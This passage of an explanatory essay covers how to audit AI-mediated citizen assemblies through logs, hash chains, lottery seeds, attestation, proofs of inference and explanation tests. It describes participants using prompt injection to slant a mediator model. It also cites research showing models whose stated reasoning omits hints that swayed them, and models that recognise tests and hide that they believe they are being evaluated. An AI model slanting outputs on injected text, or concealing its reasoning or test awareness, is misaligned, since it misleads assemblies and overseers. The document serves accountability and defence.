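where ℓ reflects the paragraph's length, α its share of letters and δ is a penalty for digits, each between 0 and 1. A paragraph normally needed a score of at least 0.50. The filter was meant to remove debris such as garbled tables, but it could also remove evidence. Take a short paragraph on repair costs with ℓ = 0.4, α = 0.7 and δ = 0.5. It scores 0.36 and would normally miss the cut. With no penalty for its figures, it would score 0.535 and pass. (A fallback rule keeps a minimum number of paragraphs, so in a short document it might survive anyway.)

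The project keeps a better record than most. Its software saves every skipped paragraph with its score, so a reader can see what the model did not receive and dispute the formula. Its public dashboard also shows the model, temperature and time of each run.

A permanent identifier for each contribution makes it easier to trace through every stage. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes such identifiers for a ledger that links what people contribute to later changes in an AI system. The proposal draws on documents from four urban planning projects, which described participation mostly as narrative. A reviewer can trace a contribution from an entry stating that critique 31 reached the model in runs 1 to 22, but not from a sentence such as "residents' concerns informed the design."

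### Views lost between stages

A contribution that reached the model can still disappear later if the software summarises in stages. According to Jigsaw, the model in the newer version of Sensemaker first summarises the quotes behind each opinion. It then combines the opinion summaries into a summary of the topic, and the topic summaries into the overview.

Suppose three people wrote that the school roof contains asbestos. The three stages might read:

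- **Opinion summary:** "Some residents report asbestos in the roof and want a survey before any work."
- **Topic summary:** "Residents value the building but have concerns about its condition."
- **Overview:** "There is strong affection for the old school, along with some practical questions."

Each sentence fairly summarises the one before it, but the last no longer mentions the asbestos. Summarisation researchers call a related fault "opinion smoothing", which *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes as merging diverse opinions into a single sentiment.

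*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studied what happens when each stage sees only the previous stage's output. Accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points on problems with definite answers. The experiments compared an instruction to pass on only the quantities and the question with one that also asked for every relationship between the quantities. They also tested giving the original problem back to a later stage. Opinions have no correct answer to score against, but the mechanism is the same, since a later stage that never receives the word "asbestos" has no way to restore it.

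A reviewer can compare the saved stages to find the step where a view dropped out and the instruction that caused it. Sensemaker already writes the opinion summaries to a separate file, which Jigsaw describes as useful for debugging, while the public report uses a file without them. Publishing both files would take almost no extra work, as would publishing two others, one with all the responses and one without those the model classified as "Other". Final reports often leave out the "Other" responses, which are likely to include any view too unusual to fit a topic.

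A person often makes the final edits. In the sample entry, the project manager changed "many members" who want homes to "some members" who "also mention housing", which saved a few words but made a large group sound like an afterthought. A reviewer couldn't find that change by studying the prompt or the model, but with the log they can find it in a minute by comparing the mediator's last draft with the ballot paper.

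### Participants' text that works as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the members' opinions as one stream of text, and it does not always keep them apart. A member can exploit this by including text in an opinion that the model treats as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. If this slants the model's output, the published system prompt will still look fair, because the slant came from the opinion.

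*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports tests of this on opinions from the British experiments behind the Habermas Machine. The tests compared statements that models wrote from the original opinions with statements they wrote after one participant's text had been turned into an attack. A model succeeded if its statement still matched the majority view. Models without special defences were widely vulnerable, especially when opinion was closely divided and when the attack was written as a reasoned instruction.

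Attacks that pushed towards the positions of conservative, pro-union manifestos succeeded more often than those that pushed towards the left and Scottish independence. The same attack could therefore help one side of an assembly more than the other. A defence that combined a detector, a structured format for opinions and further training of the model substantially reduced the failures. However, better detectors may also lead to more sophisticated attacks.

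A reviewer with the full input can search for passages addressed to the model rather than to other members. Searching isn't enough, since a member who writes "please don't forget the hall" may only be being polite. A better test is to re-run the process without the suspicious text. If heritage wins 55% of runs with one member's opinion and 10% without it, that member had far more influence than one voice in 60 should have. The reviewer still has to read the opinion, because a legitimate objection can also have a large effect, as it would under the common-ground prompt.

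If the contractor uses a detector, the log should keep whatever it blocked. Otherwise a false alarm would silence a member and there would be no record of it.

### What citations let a reader check

People are much more likely to use citations than a log of drafts, which most will never open. A citation links a sentence in a summary to the comments behind it. Jigsaw's Sensemaker includes citations in its passages on common ground and differences of opinion. A reader who hovers over one sees the original comment and how many people agreed, disagreed or passed.

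Publishing logs of every draft is a safeguard because it lets ordinary residents catch an invented comment, a distorted paraphrase or a claim of wide support that the votes contradict, even if they don't understand the model.

A summary can have accurate citations and still leave out part of the argument. Suppose it says that residents want to keep the old school, and cites four popular comments that say so. Another comment, that the town should keep it only if the repairs cost less than a new hall, drew 15 votes and so fell below Sensemaker's 20-vote minimum. Even among comments that meet the minimum, the software summarises only a sample for these passages, chosen for the clearest agreement or disagreement. A reader who checked all four citations would find them correct but wouldn't learn about the missing condition.

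Bertaglia and colleagues built their whole system around citations, so it is a good test of what citations can establish. The model had to support each topic it found with an exact quote. Plain text-matching software then compared 20,951 quotes with their sources and found a match for 99.1%, which is strong evidence that the quotes are genuine. However, the model returned nothing for 33.6% of the passages it received. Many of these were probably signatures, headings and similar text, which it was prompted to skip. Some may have been opinions that it missed, and checking quotes cannot reveal those because there is no quote to check.

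To test whether a summary is complete, a reviewer has to draw contributions at random and look for each one in the summary. If 12 out of 100 are missing, the share missing among all contributions is probably between about 6% and 20%. Some omissions will be reasonable in a short text, but the reviewer can read the 12 to see whether they have anything in common, such as coming from the same neighbourhood or expressing the same unpopular view.

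### What happens outside the log

A log records only what happens after someone switches it on. The contractor could paste the 60 opinions into the same model on another account, find a prompt that puts heritage first, and then start the official log. The log would show one prompt, one run and no rejected statements. Every entry would be true, so this is a separate problem from forged or deleted entries.

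Tuning a prompt on earlier data is even harder to object to. Suppose the contractor ran a similar assembly in the next town last year and kept the prompt that pleased the council there. Using experience to improve a product is normal, and registering the prompt in advance would not help, because the contractor had already tuned it. The council could ask for the prompt's history, including the results of earlier versions, and have an independent person test it on invented opinions that lean different ways.

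Other decisions are made away from the computer. A council officer might remark over coffee that the local paper would like a mention of heritage, and the project manager might remember it at the 22nd run. Ojewale and colleagues ask people to record approvals and waivers with their reasons, which puts a name beside each decision. But the decision-makers write the reasons themselves, and "clear and positive" would fit almost any statement. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another. The log could include the 22 runs and the officer's approval but not the conversation that connects them.

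*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades records of AI-assisted writing from T0 (no record) to T4 (a history that outsiders can verify independently). Full logs with model versions, settings and intermediate drafts reach T3, but according to the proposal, a traceable process can still produce poor text.

### How long a log takes to read

The log of a small assembly is short enough to read in full. Suppose the 60 members write opinions averaging 100 words and critiques averaging 50, and the mediator runs once in each of two rounds. With the 32 drafts, the council briefing, and about 1,000 words of prompts, edits and approvals, the log comes to about 16,000 words, which takes a little over an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the contractor ran the second round 22 times, the extra drafts would add nearly three hours of reading.

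The log of a county-wide consultation would take days to read. For a conversation of 1,000 statements, Jigsaw gives token counts that add up to 340,000 for everything Sensemaker sends to the model and 107,500 for everything the model returns. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 336,000 words, or 23 hours of reading. At the same rate, one careful reading of the log for Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas would take about 92 hours, or 12 working days, a good part of the 28 days that local leaders thought the AI report had saved them. Much of the input consists of the same comments sent several times, and reading only the model's output for Bowling Green would take about 22 hours.

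Sampling reduces the work enormously for faults that occur often. If a fault affects a share f of the entries, the chance of finding at least one example in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the software misfiled 5% of comments, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it misfiled 1%, the reviewer needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single altered sentence, because a sample of 300 entries out of 4,000 has only a 7.5% chance of including it. Reviewers should therefore read every human edit, approval and repeated run, which are usually few, and sample the thousands of routine entries. They should draw the sample themselves, since a contractor could choose one that leaves out entries showing problems.

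Ordinary software can do some of the remaining work without AI, such as counting contributions, matching quotes, listing repeated runs and marking the differences between two drafts. Another reviewer can check the results. Deciding whether a summary represents someone's view fairly takes judgement, and a reviewer may be tempted to use a second model for that.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that its specially trained judge needs about 0.03 seconds to compare one opinion with a summary, so it could make 3,940 comparisons in two minutes. Most general-purpose models took more than eight seconds per comparison and would need nearly nine hours to do the same job one comparison at a time. These models' ratings also matched people's only weakly, with correlations below 0.4 on every quality the study measured. Newer models may be better, but a reviewer should want evidence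 of that before relying on one.

An AI reviewer may also miss the same problems the mediator misses, particularly if both come from the same company. If a participant's text acted as an instruction to the mediator, it could do the same to the reviewer, which has to read the same opinions. Whoever runs the review could repeat it until they get the verdict they prefer, just as the contractor could with drafts, so the review needs its own log.

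Someone else can partly test the AI reviewer before anyone trusts its results, by removing 20 views from the summaries in a copy of the log and counting how many it reports missing. If it finds 18, it is useful for deciding which entries a person should read first. If it finds only nine, the person would do better to read a random sample.

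## Proving that the published record is the real one

A reviewer of a deliberation log usually has to trust the contractor who wrote it. The school-site contractor could run the blunt prompt but publish the common-ground one, or delete the 21 runs it rejected. Mismatches also happen by accident, as when xAI's public repository lacked a line that Grok had received.

The model's supplier can also change what runs without telling the contractor. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a policy in the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Fable. If a classifier detected that someone was using the model to develop frontier language models, Anthropic would quietly make the model's answers worse. The methods included changing the prompt and adding steering vectors, which are numbers that push a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. A contractor's log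 would not show an intervention of this kind, although the policy was not aimed at public consultations.

### Committing to the prompt in advance

A contractor can show that it settled on the prompt before the session without revealing it early. It puts the system prompt, model version, sampling settings, number of runs and selection rule in one file, and publishes the file's hash, for example in the council's minutes. After the session it publishes the file. Anyone can then compute the hash again, and if it matches the one in the minutes, the contractor hasn't changed the file since. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It works because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

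The file should also contain a long random number, which the contractor reveals with the rest. Without it, a member who suspected that the prompt was one of a few known versions could hash each version and look for a match.

A commitment takes almost no work, and reviewers need to trust only the hash function and the date on the minutes. The council should accept just one hash per session, because a contractor that published ten could later reveal whichever prompt suited it. A match shows only that the file existed on that date, so the contractor could still have sent the model something else.

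### Chaining the log

Ojewale and colleagues protect their audit trail with a hash chain. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the program computes the entry's own hash from its content and that earlier hash together. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". Here is a three-entry log for the school site, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

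| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1 opens with housing; rejected | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Run 2 opens with public money; rejected | 7c1e | b408 |
| 3 | Run 3 opens with heritage; sent to the ballot | b408 | 52fa |

If the contractor deletes entry 2, entry 3 still refers to the hash b408, but the entry now before it has the hash 7c1e. A program that replays the chain will report the mismatch.

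A more careful contractor would also change the reference in entry 3 to 7c1e and compute a new hash for that entry, say e913. The shortened log would then be consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final hash, 52fa, could tell that the contractor had rewritten it. Cutting entries off the end is easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

The chain therefore needs an outside check. Ojewale and colleagues suggest registering hashes with an external timestamping service and having each writer sign their entries. For the school site, the contractor could print the latest hash at the foot of every statement it hands out. Sixty members would then hold a copy of the hash, so someone could notice if the contractor rewrote any earlier entry. The software is simple, and Ojewale and colleagues have released a small open-source version.

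If the software lost three critiques before logging them, the hash chain would still be intact, so checking it wouldn't reveal the loss. The contractor could give each member a signed receipt containing the hash of their submission. A member whose text was missing from the log could then prove that the contractor had received it.

### Letting a lottery choose the seed

Someone who wanted a heritage opening, which wins 10% of runs, had a 90% chance of getting one within 22 runs. An honest log would expose the attempt. A public draw can make it pointless:

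1. Before members write their opinions, the contractor commits to the prompt, model version, settings and selection rule, and to a single run of sixteen drafts.
2. When submissions close, it publishes a hash of the full input, with the opinions in a fixed order.
3. That evening's national lottery numbers, hashed together with the input's hash, become the seed.
4. The contractor runs the mediator once, and a reviewer with the same model can repeat the run.

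If inference is deterministic, the draw determines all sixteen drafts before anyone has read them. Running the mediator again produces the same drafts, so the contractor can't get a second 10% chance at the heritage opening by claiming that the first run crashed.

The contractor has to commit to the input before the draw. Otherwise it could keep the official seed and try 22 harmless-looking changes to the input, such as different orders of the opinions, until one produced the opening it wanted. The revision round needs its own commitment and draw, because the members' critiques are new input.

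This method means waiting a day and trusting the lottery. It also requires a machine with exactly repeatable output, which many commercial services don't offer. On an ordinary service, the contractor could repeat the run until rounding noise happened to settle a near-tie the way the contractor wanted.

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

Some processors support attestation, which lets a reviewer check what software they are running. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys that the machine's operator never has. When software loads, the hardware measures it, in effect by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The reviewer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

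The reviewer also has to know which source code the measurement corresponds to. Hatta points out that publishing source code does not protect users from a tampered build unless outsiders can compile the same code into an identical program. The Debian project and others have worked on these reproducible builds for over a decade. The attested program must also check the hashes of the prompt and the weights, because otherwise a genuine program could load the wrong prompt from disk.

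Attestation barely slows a model down if engineers configure it well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of models on one machine with the protection on and then off. MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and about 3% on eight. Standard software without the right settings lost 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and did not test whether the protection holds.

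Someone with physical access to the machine can defeat attestation. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, including the ones used for attestation. With those keys, an attacker can run an AI model with no protection. *TEE Anchor* explains that the weakness exists because the hardware encrypts the same data at the same address identically every time, and that fixing this requires new hardware. AMD (2025), in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, said it planned no fix because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks.

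Attestation from a server in the contractor's own office is therefore weak evidence, since the contractor has access to the machine and may have a motive to attack it. A machine rented from a large cloud company provides better evidence, because guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Reviewers would still have to trust the cloud company and the chip makers.

### Recomputing part of a run

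If the weights are available, a reviewer can check the calculation itself. Different machines round numbers slightly differently even when they run the model correctly, and an ordinary hash changes completely when a single digit does. *TOPLOC* (2025) therefore uses a locality-sensitive hash, which stays similar when the numbers it summarises are similar. The provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values during the run. The reviewer then feeds the finished text through the same model and checks that the values are close enough.

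In tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. It used less than a thousandth of the storage needed to record the values directly, and checking was much faster than the original run.

If a provider forced the first word of a statement and let the model continue, matching internal values would not reveal it, because the model would process the forced word normally. The reviewer has to repeat the sampling with the same seed to catch this. *DiFR* (2025), a later method, is also designed to work when honest results vary between runs.

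In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that these checks need the weights, the complete input and the seed, which a customer of a closed model never has. If a deliberation used an open model and published its full log, reviewers would have all three. They would then need to trust only their own copy of the model and the tolerance allowed for rounding differences.

A reviewer can also check a run without the full set of weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every internal value of a run, then reveals the values and weights along a few randomly chosen paths through the model. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. The reviewer sees very little of the calculation, so a small change could go undetected. Repeated checks make detection more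 likely, so the method suits a service with thousands of requests better than an assembly with 32 drafts.

### Proofs of the whole calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets someone without the weights confirm that a particular model produced a particular output. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so a company can keep its weights secret.

Such proofs are possible because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider makes the following claim, with a slash between the rows of each matrix:

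(1 2 / 3 4) × (5 6 / 7 8) = (19 22 / 43 50)

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3. Multiplying the second matrix by this pair gives (23, 31), and multiplying the first matrix by that result gives (85, 193). Multiplying the claimed answer by the original pair also gives (85, 193), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196.

Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns each takes 125 billion multiplications by the standard method, while the check takes 75 million. The provider must not know the check's random numbers before it commits to an answer, or it could choose a wrong answer that passes. Modern proof systems apply related random checks to a model's entire calculation.

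Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* cites 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove. Proving on ordinary processors is still slow, even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large with only 16 tokens of context.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which produces zero-knowledge proofs. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's measured performance. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system that covers longer texts but does not hide the model's weights.

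| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Time to prove, on one graphics chip | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Overhead compared with running the model | About 72 times, or 94 under the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |

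FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes, once per model, to commit to the weights. The two overheads have different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show which system is more efficient.

FlashProve would not yet suit the school-site mediator. Its tests covered 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, enough for seven of the 60 opinions. According to Solberg, who built the rival system, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, and only against the model's most likely choice. It does not check random sampling. Anthropic also warns that its paper, its computer-checked protocol and the running code might not match exactly, so users must trust that the code does what the theorems describe.

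Sable covers every token of a reply, along with the sampling and a seed that the server did not choose. In the revision round, the school-site input would be about 15,000 tokens. Solberg proved a text of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, so sixteen drafts would take less than two hours on one chip and cost about $4.40 at the price Solberg used. An assembly could easily wait that long. Sable's lack of secrecy also does little harm if the weights are already public and the contractor will publish the log anyway.

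The larger drawback is that Sable's proofs apply to a changed version of the model, rewritten in whole numbers because ordinary rounding varies from machine to machine. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the rewritten Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The contractor would have to use the rewritten model for the assembly, and any tests for leanings would have to be run on that version.

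Song, an independent researcher, avoids the rewrite by running the ordinary model and then proving a random sample of its steps, within a tolerance for rounding. The proof can also cover a hidden system prompt and the sampling rule. But with the default thresholds, a provider could get just under half the computation wrong, or substitute just under half the generated tokens, and still pass.

That tolerance makes sense for catching a company that swaps in a cheaper model, because the swap affects nearly every step, but it is much too loose to catch a change in framing. If a provider forced the opening word "Four" and let the model continue, only one of about 160 tokens would break the sampling rule, but the statement would open with heritage. Song says that the system does not protect against small changes like this. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation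 for the proof and would still not catch a single forced word.

All these proof systems assume a customer who distrusts the company running the model. In an assembly, the contractor may be both that customer and the party reviewers distrust. Sable takes its seed from a random value supplied by the customer, so a contractor could submit the same request 22 times with different values and receive 22 valid proofs. The lottery draw would prevent this.

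### What an assembly could use now

It is unclear whether any deliberation platform uses these methods yet. The performance tests all used general-purpose models, and Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their log with examples from a bank and a health service.

A council could still adopt the simplest of these methods for its next assembly. A hash in the minutes, a chained log and a lottery seed need no special hardware beyond a machine with repeatable output. If the contractor uses an open model on such a machine, a reviewer can repeat the run, and a cryptographic proof adds little. When the weights are secret, proofs and attestation are more useful, but the model's owner has to provide them.

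Even if the contractor committed to the common-ground prompt, drew the seed in public and proved every token, the words "that no member disputes" would still put housing first and give homes 32 votes. The contractor could also have tuned the prompt before the first commitment, perhaps using last year's survey of the town to predict what members would write.

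## Why one framing was chosen over another

Suppose the school-site statement opened with heritage, and a reviewer has confirmed that the log is complete and genuine. A member who wanted homes asks why heritage came first. The member could mean any of three questions:

- Which part of the input or settings made the difference? If the prompt, the opinions or the model had been different, would the statement have opened with something else? The answer would be a cause.
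- What happened inside the model between reading the opinions and writing "Four generations"? The answer would be a mechanism.
- Is there a good reason for a statement about this site to begin with its past? The answer would be a justification.

The log doesn't show why the model produced one framing rather than another. The model received a prompt, a council briefing and 60 opinions together, and the log doesn't show which of these influenced the statement. It stores text and settings, but not the many intermediate results that the model computed. The assembly officer's note, "clear and positive", is evidence that someone approved the statement, but it doesn't establish whether they should have.

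The cause of a framing can also differ from its justification. If rounding noise decided a near-tie between "Families" and "Four", that would explain the opening without justifying it. The council could still defend the opening by pointing out that 48 of the 60 members mentioned heritage, even if that count had no effect on the draw.

### What the reward model's scores explain

The scores are the closest thing in the log to a reason, because the mediator used them to choose the statement. Suppose the mediator chose from three drafts, and the reward model predicted how strongly each member would endorse each one on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the table short, members with the same first choice have the same predictions.

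| Members | Housing first | Money first | Heritage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 who want homes | 95 | 55 | 35 |
| 11 who want a sale | 45 | 80 | 40 |
| 13 who want a conversion | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| 24 undecided | 75 | 60 | 80 |
| Average of all 60 | 65.9 | 61.6 | 66.9 |
| Lowest prediction | 40 | 55 | 35 |

The heritage draft wins under a rule that takes the highest average rating. It also wins under the Schulze method, because 37 of the 60 predicted ballots rank it above each of the others. A worst-off rule ranks each draft by the rating its least satisfied member gives it. Under that rule, the money draft wins because nobody rates it below 55, and the heritage draft comes last.

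This partly answers the member's question. Heritage won because the contractor's rule let 37 people outvote 23, and a rule that protected the least satisfied would have chosen differently. The table also shows that a small error in the reward model's estimates could have changed the result. If the model had overestimated the undecided members' support for the heritage draft by three points, housing should have won on the average. An error of six points would have reversed the Schulze result too.

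The log doesn't include reasons for the predicted scores, because the reward model is another neural network and outputs only a number. A score of 35 might reflect what the supporters of homes wrote, or a preference for short sentences among the people who rated the training examples. The contractor can at least test the predictions against the rankings members give when they see several statements. It could also show members their own predicted scores before the vote and let them correct any that are wrong.

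The scores can't show that predicted endorsement was the right target either. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine's design places too much value on agreement and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions. An assembly that wanted a clear account of its disagreements would have little reason to care which draft had the highest predicted endorsement.

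### Asking the model for its reasons

The contractor could ask the mediator why it opened with heritage, and a current model would probably reply with a fluent paragraph about the school's place in the town's memory. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The log could include it if the provider releases it.

The model generated both texts word by word, as it did the statement, and neither is a direct record of the calculation. The question also affects the explanation. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that prompting a model is an intervention, not a neutral observation. In one of Johnson's 2022 tests, Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers to a question about family when Johnson changed "important" to "unimportant". LaMDA is long out of date, but asking a model "Why did you put heritage first?" still invites it to defend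 heritage.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary from run to run even when the input stays the same. A single explanation is therefore weak evidence of why a framing was chosen. Asking for an explanation along with an answer can also make the answer worse, so the contractor should finish the statement before asking for reasons, and then ask several times.

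Researchers have measured how often models' stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, which set the usual design. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions and inserted hints pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a suggestion from a user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed account isn't necessarily more honest.

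Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and nearly 42,000 runs. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that invited the model to agree with somebody's stated view, the overall figure was 53.9%. A mediator that reads 60 opinions is constantly exposed to that kind of influence. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

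A log that keeps only the visible answer loses even more. In Young's keyword counts, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers visible to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed the answer, drawn from the same set of questions and models. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them, with rates for individual models from 19.6% to 94.7%. If the mediator produces a chain of thought, the contractor should save it, although a missing mention of an influence doesn't prove there was none.

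More capable models still have the problem. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (September 2026) examines the decisions of GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in scenarios where one option was to halt a deployment. In a first, coarse classification, 92% to 100% of the models' rationales fell under a single heading, "expected value", so the stated reasons barely distinguished one decision from another. The researchers also edited the scenarios, and the models' explanations omitted some of the edits that substantially changed decisions. The researchers fairly caution that a changed number is easier to name than a changed passage of prose, but a mediator's input is almost entirely prose.

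There is also evidence in favour of these explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do next. A second model saw the first model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and guessed its answer about a slightly different patient. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

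gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesser is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

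However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessers got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma about a vehicle, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

A mediator's explanation of its framing helps a reviewer by suggesting what to test. If the explanation is that heritage came first because most members mentioned it, the reviewer can edit the opinions so that more members mention money than heritage and see whether the opening changes.

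It is less clear that the mediator is a better source on its own reasons than another model would be. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and found no such advantage. Each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well after training on the same data. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the question remains open. A reviewer could reasonably ask a second model for hypotheses too.

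### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while running. A full explanation would trace how the model got from the 60 opinions to the word "Four". Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse-engineering of a model still felt far out of reach, and that the team had turned to more practical problems.

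Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding models' mechanisms, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A council that upgrades its mediator may therefore get a less informative chain of thought.

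Partial methods already produce useful results. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted the internal pattern associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team cites this as a success for interpretability. The experiment established a cause inside the model without fully explaining the mechanism.

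Another method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, but the team found that they became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it.

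For the school site, such a tool might show that the model represented "nostalgia" or "the council's preference" just before it wrote the opening. That would be a good clue, but the model could represent an idea without the idea affecting what it wrote.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this kind of clue helps explain ordinary behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from a smaller model and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the smaller model's behaviour. Opus could consult one of three tools that read activations, including the one that translates them into language. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the resulting behaviour, but explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

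The same kinds of tool have helped to uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such behaviour tends to leave unusual traces, so the tools might be more useful for detecting a planted preference for one option than for explaining why an ordinary model opened with heritage. They also need access to the model's activations, which a contractor using a closed commercial model doesn't have.

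### Changing one element at a time

A reviewer can look for causes without examining the model's internals by changing one part of the process, rerunning the process many times and counting the results. xAI's deletion of lines from Grok's prompt was such a test. Karvonen and colleagues automated the method. Their AI investigator detects something odd in a model's responses, tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 responses to each. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

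Small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's output. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. In another case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, and renaming two of the code's parameters cut that number to one.

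For the school site, the reviewer would repeat the whole process and record which consideration came first. Suppose the contractor used the common-ground prompt, and the unchanged process again opens with housing in 60 of 100 runs and heritage in 10. The reviewer then makes four changes, one at a time, with 100 runs for each:

| Change | Housing first, out of 100 | Difference | 95% margin of error |
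|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "that no member disputes" | 22 | −38 | ±13 |
| Remove the council briefing | 45 | −15 | ±14 |
| Shuffle the opinions before each run | 56 | −4 | ±14 |
| Use another model | 71 | +11 | ±13 |

The margin allows for the luck of the draw in both sets of runs. If housing comes first in a share p₁ of the original runs and p₂ of the changed ones, with n runs of each, the margin is

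1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the deleted phrase, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0024 + 0.0017), or about 13 percentage points. Chance could not plausibly produce a drop of 38 points, so the phrase matters.

The result for the briefing is less certain, because the drop only just exceeds its margin of error. If a reviewer makes four changes that have no effect, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one will appear "significant", so the briefing test needs repeating. The test did not detect an effect from the order of the opinions, but the data are compatible with a drop of as much as 18 points.

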